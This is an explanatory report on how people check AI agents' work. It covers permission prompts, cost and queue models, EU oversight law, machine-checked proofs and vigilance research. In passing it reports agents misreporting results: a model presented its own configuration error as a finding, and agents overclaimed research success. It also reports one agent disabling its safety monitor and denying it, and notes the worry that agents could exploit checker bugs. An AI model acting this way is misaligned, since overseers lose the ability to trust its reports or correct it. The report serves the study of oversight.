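# Human review of AI agents' work: interfaces, risk ranking and reviewer fatigue as limits on adoption

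## What it means to check an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor, with little human input between steps. Companies sell agents for office work, programming and research. The product page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, lists filling out online forms, updating customer records, organizing a calendar and drafting email summaries among the tasks it can take over. Human review is the checking a person does before relying on an agent's work, such as reading a report before it goes to a client or deciding whether the agent may make a payment.

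Checking an AI agent's work means deciding whether it is acceptable, which takes human time and expertise. Agents now produce code, documents and actions faster than the people working with them can review, so human review may limit how much useful work anyone can get from agents. If it does, the limit could come from reviewer fatigue, a shortage of qualified reviewers, or both.

### A small task from request to approval

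Suppose a volunteer who looks after a swimming club's website asks an agent to raise the annual fee on the sign-up form from £60 to £66 and email the members about it. The agent opens the site's code, searches for the old fee, edits the file that holds it, loads the form in a browser to see the new figure, and drafts an email. The trace is the record of all this, made up of the agent's stated reasoning, its commands, the pages it visited, and any screenshots.

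Before the email goes out to 140 people, the software pauses and shows the volunteer a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The code change arrives separately as a pull request, a proposed edit that shows the old lines beside the new ones. Someone must approve it before it joins the code behind the live site.

Now suppose the site calculates the junior fee as half the adult fee, so it rises from £30 to £33. The volunteer never mentioned juniors, and the club's committee had meant to keep their fee at £30. The email also quotes £33, because the agent took its figures from the updated form. The pull request shows only the change to the adult fee, which the volunteer asked for.

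### Where a person can step in

The volunteer had three chances to catch this. Many agents can write out a plan before they start, and a plan is the easiest thing to check because it takes a minute to read and an objection wastes no finished work. But an agent that has not yet opened the code cannot list the junior fee in its plan, so the volunteer would probably have approved the plan.

A permission prompt appears during the work, at the last moment when a refusal can still prevent harm. This timing matters a great deal for an email and much less for an edit that anyone can undo. However, the prompt shows the reviewer little information. The volunteer sees a polite message with two prices in it and has to remember, unaided, that juniors pay £30. Prompts also interrupt the reviewer, perhaps dozens of times in a session, and experimenters have seen people approve dangerous actions when prompted.

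The finished result gives a reviewer the most to inspect. The volunteer can try signing up a child on the new form and see the wrong price. But by then the agent has done the work, and anything irreversible has already happened. Programmers partly avoid this problem by using pull requests, which let a reviewer see the completed work before it takes effect. A reviewer can't hold back an email that the agent has already sent.

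### Why this is harder than checking a chatbot's answer

A chatbot answers a question with a single text, usually a short one, about something the user was already thinking about. An agent's run is longer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of its working speed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Few people will read through a trace of 40 minutes of clicks and commands, and a faster model doesn't help them read it any faster.

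Longer tasks also have more steps where an error can occur. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and nothing corrects its errors, it will get the whole task right about 61% of the time (0.99^50). This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real agents test their work and fix some of their errors. The calculation also leaves out that one error can make later steps wrong, as when the junior fee ended up in the email.

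A more serious case comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A reader of the write-up would have seen a clear result with a number attached, but the error was in a setting several steps earlier.

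Hidden assumptions are difficult for a similar reason, and some researchers have built interfaces that list them for the reviewer. Omissions may be even more difficult. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention the deadline. A seller must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, so Anna will lose the break if the sale is delayed past about the end of August 2027. A reviewer could check every sentence of the answer against Anna's records and find nothing wrong, and would notice the omission only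 if they already knew the rule.

A reviewer also lacks the knowledge that comes from doing the work. Someone who writes a report herself knows which figures she looked up twice and which she took on trust. The reviewer of an agent's report has to rebuild that knowledge from the trace or redo parts of the job. Relying on the agent's own summary would take much less effort, but ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor from a program and then falsely told its user that it had not. Such false denials may well be rare, and overstated success is a more ordinary worry. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique to match one from a recent human-written paper. The best attempts reached 15%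 of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

### Why people still have to check

The simplest reason to check agents' work is that they still make mistakes, including on ordinary professional tasks. In October 2026, Epoch gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's jobs, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about the context that a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch scored the output by the share of requirements it met on a rubric that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6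 Astra led with 65%, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a human had submitted it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors of those two models and four others. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

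This is a small test by one employer with demanding standards, and the ban on human help makes it harsher than normal use, where someone would correct the agent partway through. Agents are also clearly improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 gets it right in one try most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Still, an average of 82% means that nearly one requirement in five goes unmet, and a reviewer has to check the work to find out which.

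The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often human evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. Fable 5 is already an older model, so 15.8% probably understates what current agents can do.

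Figures like these, and advice on what to look for, go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared in newer models, and another 34% as weakened. In 2023, for example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake; recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any. The findings that held up mostly concern preferences and judgment. If that pattern extends to agents' work, the errors that remain are harder to find than a fake citation, which anyone can expose by searching for it. Noticing a badly chosen emphasis, for example, requires knowledge of the subject.

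An obvious alternative to human review is to have another AI check the work, but AI judges tend to prefer their own output. Queen and Zou found that this preference had grown stronger since the effect was first reported. Hong saw it at Epoch too, where models preferred their own work to better work by humans. This is a reason to distrust a model's judgment of its own work, but not other automatic checks, such as tests that run the code.

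People would keep reading agents' work even if the errors went away, because they have preferences they haven't stated. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model crammed in too much information, whereas an Epoch designer drew a clean and simple chart. The swimming club's committee might or might not want the email to apologize for the increase. People often find out what they want when they see a draft that lacks it. For an agent that writes a team's project updates, Microsoft's *Decide which parts of your team’s project update to automate* recommends leaving the choice of emphasis entirely to people, because emphasis shapes what readers notice and readers can't see what was left out.

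Microsoft recommends the same for the final review, in this case because "you're accountable". An accountant who signs a tax return is responsible for it, even if she did little of the preparation herself. This duty does not depend on error rates, so it remains as agents improve unless a profession or legislature decides to relax it.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess students or judge who qualifies for a loan. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

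The article says overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

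These duties have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved their start to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Many everyday agents, including one that edits a club's website, fall outside the high-risk class. Where Article 14 does apply, it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must find, so a company could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still give them 20 seconds for each case.

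### Running out of time and checking badly

Catch rate and false alarm rate measure how well a reviewer checks an AI agent's work. Suppose agents submit 200 pull requests and 20 of them contain a serious fault. A reviewer who stops 15 of the 20 has a catch rate of 75%. If she also sends back 9 of the 180 sound ones, her false alarm rate is 5%. Both measures are needed, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Approving the other five faulty pull requests is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong.

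Review capacity is the amount of work that the available qualified people can check properly in a given time. Three reviewers who each have two hours a day and need 20 minutes per pull request can check 18 a day. If agents deliver 30, the reviewers can leave 12 waiting, let 12 through unread, or cut their time to 12 minutes per pull request and check all 30. In the first two cases, the share of errors they catch in the work they do read need not change.

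Review fatigue is a fall in care or accuracy as a person checks more items. When the items are permission prompts, it is usually called approval fatigue. A reviewer might catch nine of the first ten faults in a day but only five of the last ten, even with no backlog and every item reviewed on time. People also check badly for reasons unrelated to how much they have already reviewed. Automation bias can lead someone to approve even the first item without checking it properly, and a reviewer without the right expertise will overlook Anna's deadline even when she isn't tired.

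In practice, reviewers' time and care affect each other. A growing queue pushes reviewers to hurry, and shorter sessions, the usual remedy for fatigue, reduce capacity. Lack of time and lack of care are also hard to tell apart in a company's records, because rushed and tired reviewers can both leave a log of short review times and many approvals. Measuring the share of faults that reviewers catch also requires knowing where the faults were, either because an experimenter planted them or because they were discovered later.

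## Models of the cost of checking

Handing a task to an agent saves time only if checking the result and dealing with its faults takes less time than doing the task by hand. Let h be the time the task takes by hand, r the time a reviewer needs to check the agent's version, p the chance that this version is acceptable, and d the reviewer's catch rate. L is the cost of an error that she misses, converted into minutes of work. Suppose that she never rejects acceptable work, that a person redoes by hand whatever she rejects, and that the agent's own running time costs nothing. Delegation then pays if

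r + (1 − p)[d·h + (1 − d)·L] < h

The reviewer spends r on each check. The work is faulty in a share 1 − p of cases. If she catches the fault, the task still takes h, and if she misses it, someone eventually bears the loss L.

### A worked example

Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand and 20 minutes to check. The agent gets it right 80% of the time, and a missed error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours of apologies and repairs. With a catch rate of 0.9, each delegated task costs 42.8 minutes on average: 20 for checking, 10.8 for redoing the faults she caught and 12 for the ones she missed. With a catch rate of 0.5 the average is 86 minutes, 60 of them from missed errors, and she would have done better to ignore the agent. The agent is equally good in both cases, so careless review alone can erase the gain. Break-even is at a catch rate of about 74%. I.e. a reviewer can be fairly good and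 still lose time. (These catch rates are invented; the experiments in the next section measured real ones.)

With the same numbers, each percentage point of catch rate saves (1 − p)(L − h)/100, or about 1.1 minutes. A reviewer who cuts her checking time from 20 minutes to 10 therefore saves time overall only if her catch rate falls by less than about nine percentage points.

If the reviewer checks everything, a better agent can make her at most three times as fast as she is by hand, because even flawless work takes 20 minutes per task to check. To go beyond that, she has to check faster or stop checking. With a catch rate of 0.9, stopping saves time once the agent is right more than about 96% of the time. At 98%, for example, unchecked work loses 12 minutes per task to errors, while checked work takes about 22 minutes in total.

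The reviewer's false alarm rate f, the share of acceptable work wrongly rejected, is one of the more important assumptions. If a person redoes the wrongly rejected work, the average time per task rises by p·f·h. That is 2.4 minutes when f is 5%, but 14.4 minutes when f is 30%, which would cancel most of the time saved.

The assumption that people redo rejected work by hand is also outdated, at least for code. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged into popular open-source projects and found that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the later fixes. But letting the agent try again changes the example little. If each new attempt has the same chance of success and needs another 20-minute check, the average total is 39 minutes at a catch rate of 0.9 and 89 minutes at 0.5. The second figure is slightly worse than before because each new attempt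 gives a careless reviewer another chance to miss an error.

The weakest part of the formula is probably L, the average loss from a fault, because it combines faults as different as a typo and a deleted database. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults may still miss the most harmful one. Companies that rank work by risk are trying to spend review time where a fault would cause a large loss.

### Capacity and queues

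A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking work at 20 minutes per item can check 18 items, however many agents are running. If she also has to redo the faulty work she catches within those six hours, each delegated task takes 30.8 minutes of her time on average, so she completes about 12 a day, compared with six by hand. A few agents are enough to roughly double her output, and adding more does not increase it further.

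Delays begin well before the work reaches her limit. For a single queue in which items arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard formula gives the average time W from an item's arrival to the end of its check:

W = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 10 items a day, the averages are as follows.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a finished check | Average number of items waiting or under review |
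|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average turnaround time, because a reviewer can't use idle time on a quiet day to check work that hasn't arrived yet. With plenty of slack, she clears each burst of work before the next one comes, but with almost none, the bursts pile up. A little extra capacity therefore helps a lot near the limit. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average turnaround time from two days to two-thirds of a day.

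At 10 arrivals or more the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows as long as work keeps arriving. Real queues rarely keep growing, because programmers submit less or reviewers hurry. Reviewers who hurry keep the queue short but miss more errors, so a short queue is weak evidence that review is keeping up. The section on software firms covers measured review delays.

### From one reviewer to a whole economy

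Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the economy as a whole. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work.) They follow two costs. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls slowly if at all, because checking takes human time and experience, and people may have to wait to see how a decision turns out. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Crossing the two costs gives four zones:

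| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Converting a thousand invoices to a new format might belong in the Safe Industrial Zone, since anyone can compare totals. A ten-year investment plan might belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, since an agent can write it in minutes but the plan's flaws may take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced output that people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

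They predict that firms in the Runaway Risk Zone will put unchecked work into use instead of slowing down, because each firm keeps the gains and leaves part of the harm to others. The worked example shows how this could happen if the firm bears only a fifth of the cost of a missed error, 120 minutes instead of 600. Unchecked work then costs the firm 24 minutes per task, compared with 33 for checked work and 60 for work by hand. A sensible manager would skip the check, even though the errors cost the firm and others a total of 120 minutes per task, twice the cost of doing the work by hand.

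Catalini and colleagues also expect qualified reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and firms are automating the junior jobs where they would have learned. Meanwhile, senior experts are turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. If the theory is right, a company could prevent fatigue with short shifts, give its reviewers excellent software, and still run out of people who can judge a tax return.

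This is a theory, and much of its support comes from other people's studies. For example, on the loss of junior jobs, the paper cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, mainly where AI replaces work instead of assisting it. This finding fits the prediction, but a shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to follow and might have other causes.

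### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that checking stays expensive is the one that everything else rests on, and it is open to doubt in several ways. Catalini and colleagues themselves list tools that condense an agent's behavior into signals an expert can read quickly as one of three forces that could prevent the bad outcome. (The others are faster training of experts and agents that fall back on cautious behavior when oversight weakens.)

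A firm can also learn how often an agent is right by checking a random sample of its work instead of every item. If a reviewer checks 74 randomly chosen items carefully and finds no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent is right more than 96% of the time, which was the point in the worked example where checking everything stopped being worthwhile. Those checks take her about four days, whether the agent has produced a thousand items or a million. But a clean sample is weak evidence about rare disasters, and the firm needs a new sample when the agent or the type of work changes. Sampling also fails in the hard part of the Runaway Risk Zone, where even a careful expert can't tell whether one item is acceptable.

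AI checkers may share the blind spots of the agents they check. Catalini and colleagues argue that they do, because both have learned the same assumptions, and that using AI to verify AI therefore creates false confidence. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same faults. Queen and Zou found that AI judges prefer their own output, which suggests that the errors do overlap. The amount of overlap surely depends on the pair, though, since a program that recalculates every total in a report has little in common with the language model that wrote the report.

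The prediction that firms will skip the check holds only if they escape a good part of the harm. This is plausible for a company that publishes low-quality articles, but much less so for one that signs audits or runs its own payment system. A firm that would bear the full 600 minutes in the worked example would check. The section on software firms covers data on whether they have slowed down and estimates of how far AI effort can replace human effort.

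It is also unclear how many tasks are both cheap to automate and impossible to check. An Epoch AI analysis found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, and models are easier to train in them because correctness can be checked automatically. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. If so, agents would improve most at the work that is easiest to check, and tasks might enter the Runaway Risk Zone more slowly than the theory implies. Plausible but mediocre work would still be cheap to produce in every field.

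### Checking only the end of a run of steps

Catalini and colleagues expect the burden of checking to outgrow people's capacity as agents do more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for agents to do more without adding to that burden. It models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step manually, or have an AI do it and review the output. The AI can also pass its output to another AI step without review. A run of AI steps with one human review at the end is called a chain.

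Their example is a data scientist's project with five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. She does the first and last steps herself. The AI does the middle three as a chain, and she checks only the report. In the model, checking a chain takes the same time however many steps it has, so the only drawback of giving the AI one more neighboring step is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds. The AI can therefore be the better choice even for a step that the data scientist would do better, such as finding the data, because doing it herself would break the chain and create another handover.

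Suppose each AI step succeeds 95% of the time, a check takes 20 minutes and always finds a fault, and the AI starts again after a failure. Checking three steps separately takes 63 minutes on average, while checking only the end of the chain takes 23. How long the chain can usefully be depends on the AI's reliability. If each step succeeds only 70% of the time, checking only the end still saves time for a chain of three (58 minutes against 86), but takes longer for a chain of seven (243 against 200). Demirer and colleagues therefore expect sudden changes. A slightly better AI may make no difference until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the firm reorganizes several steps at once.

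All of this depends on the final check finding faults from earlier steps. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same effort whether or not the AI also found the data. That seems right for judging whether the report is clear and answers the question, but it seems wrong for judging whether the numbers are true. If the AI pulled last year's customers by mistake, the charts and text could still agree with each other, and the data scientist would have to check the database to find the error. The badly set limit in Epoch's pilot experiment was a fault of this kind.

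A chain of three steps, each done acceptably 95% of the time, produces acceptable work about 86% of the time. With h, r and L unchanged, the break-even formula shows that the chain takes 36 minutes at a catch rate of 0.9 and 67 minutes at 0.5. Chaining is therefore worthwhile only when errors remain visible at the end. It is also risky when a middle step can't be undone, such as paying an invoice.

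Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining a US database of occupational tasks with ratings of which tasks AI could help with and records of how people use Anthropic's AI. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent in a workflow. People use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered, even when the overall share of suitable steps is the same. Similar steps are also more likely to go to AI in occupations where the neighboring steps do. A language model supplied the order of the steps, which weakens the evidence. More importantly, the tests cover only where people use AI, so they don't show whether a check at the end catches errors made in the middle.

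### A proof of 17 million lines

The strongest counterexample to the idea that checking must stay laborious comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof with the AI model Claude, and it is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line per second for six hours a day would need more than two years to read it once, even without stopping to understand it.

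Nobody had to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because it is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. On the day of the release, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

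People still had work to do, and most of it concerned the statement of the theorem. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers. A two-line version in Lean that looks right at first glance is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

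In that example the mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

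This part was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files support it. The community wrote a separate file containing only the statement and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

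People also had to decide whether to trust the checking programs. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found several bugs in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026, partly because AI had become so good at finding them. Some users worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he built a new checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community blog lists it among the programs that checked Alpöge's proof, and says these checks ran on an exported copy that could not execute any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

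The community partly addressed the worry about shared blind spots by using checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, so a bug in one would probably not be in the others. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the same family of AI as the one behind the proof. That matters little, since the verdict came from the checking programs and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves.

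For a proof checked in Lean, the catch rate in the break-even formula is close to 1, and the checking time depends on the length of the statement instead of the length of the proof. Lean, Mathlib and the checkers took a lot of work to build, but people can reuse them for every later proof. The advantage shrinks when the statement is long. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

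A proof can also be verified without people understanding why it works. The checkers did not explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof, and the Lean community blog looks forward to mathematicians doing so.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers already use automatic tests to check software, but a test covers only the cases that someone thought of. Many of the qualities that people want in code are also hard to express as a test.

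In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 agent-written pull requests from three of those projects, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

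The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the problem. The tests seem to reject valid solutions only rarely. In a small extra sample, they did so for one of 27 problems. Failing the tests is therefore a good reason to send work back without human review, but reviewers still have to do most of their usual checking on work that passes.

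If p is only 0.5 in the worked example, delegation takes 77 minutes per task even with a catch rate of 0.9, compared with 60 minutes by hand. This overstates the problem for code, because an agent can often fix poor style after a one-line comment, and a missed style fault wastes far less than ten hours. The maintainers judged that the human solutions were on average about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of their rejections were probably requests for small changes.

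The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents would very likely do better. METR saw signs that agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this result was fragile and disappeared when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

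Some newer evidence suggests that the gap persists. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company, where 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an agent can pass most of an assignment's tests and still not finish it. The benchmark also requires agents to find out what people want, in addition to writing code.

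A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that an agent's change is free of errors either. Barnett compared the accepted agent pull requests with 5,044 accepted human ones from the same projects and period, and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. The comparison doesn't show whether reviewers were less careful with agents' code or whether its faults were harder to see.

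METR's most recent look at AI abilities points to the same divide outside ordinary programming. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for judgment to METR's usual tests. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, a decision no program could have made for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If agents keep improving fastest where a machine can check the result, more of the work left for human reviewers will need an expert to judge it, with no test to narrow it down first.

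## Experiments on attention and approval prompts

In the break-even example, delegating work to an agent saved time only if the reviewer caught at least 74% of the faults. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured a real catch rate for one kind of review, the permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and put one clearly dangerous command among the prompts each tester saw. They refused it 13.6% of the time.

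Programmers usually blame this on approval fatigue, a phrase that covers at least four problems. People lose attention during a long watch, miss things that rarely occur, stop noticing warnings they have seen many times, and let a machine's judgment replace their own. Psychologists studied all four long before AI agents existed. Each problem needs a different remedy. A break restores attention, for example, but doesn't change how rarely dangerous commands appear.

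### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, and the longer they watched, the more German submarines they missed. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the laboratory test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built to study the problem. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and had to report each time it skipped a step. The pointer did this 12 times in 20 minutes (1% of its moves). Some volunteers watched for two hours, while others did two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour rest.

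Accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. Many later experiments found the same early drop, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. The volunteers who rested recovered completely. Mackworth also telephoned some volunteers after an hour to encourage them, and their performance improved sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Companies will probably gain little by just telling reviewers to stay alert.

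Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Suppose an observer catches 80% of the signals at first and 60% an hour later. She may have become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or she may have stopped looking for a while. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of such decisions, separates ability from reluctance by taking false alarms into account. It measures ability as

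d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. If her false alarms fall from 10% to about 3% over the same hour, d′ stays at 2.1 and she has only become more reluctant. If they stay at 10%, d′ drops to 1.5, and she really is worse at seeing the difference.

In many of these experiments people make almost no false alarms at the start, so the rate can't fall further, and an observer who has only become more reluctant to report a signal looks like one who has lost ability. Klein and Feltmate think this explains some of the reported losses of ability but not all of them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes newer studies that estimate reluctance, lapses of attention and loss of ability together. The first study found all three, but the later ones confirmed only reluctance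 and lapses of attention.

It's unclear how much of this applies to permission prompts. Mackworth's skip was over in a second, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays visible. Fading attention is therefore a bigger worry for someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past than for someone who has to click on each one. Still, a prompt that stays on the screen helps only if the person reads it before clicking.

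### Faults that are rare

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, describes his experiment in which untrained volunteers looked for guns and knives in bags. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did. But volunteers had to search 1,000 bags to see 20 weapons in the rare condition, compared with 40 bags in the common one, so the longer session could explain some of the difference.

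Data from a game about airport security make it less likely that tiredness alone explains why people miss rare items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes how players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players met common and rare items in the same game, so tiredness can't easily account for the gap. However, they would also have had less practice at recognizing the rare ones.

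Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and his colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. Dangerous commands from a good coding agent may be even rarer.

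Some of these misses happen because people respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who rarely see a target speed up and often press "nothing there" even though they noticed it. They can correct many of these errors if allowed to. This suggests a simple safeguard for agents, which is to give the user a few seconds to take back an approval before the command runs.

Another explanation is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the program asked whether they had just been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding the T's rarity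 to a model that already included mind wandering improved the model little. Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity probably has some direct effect.

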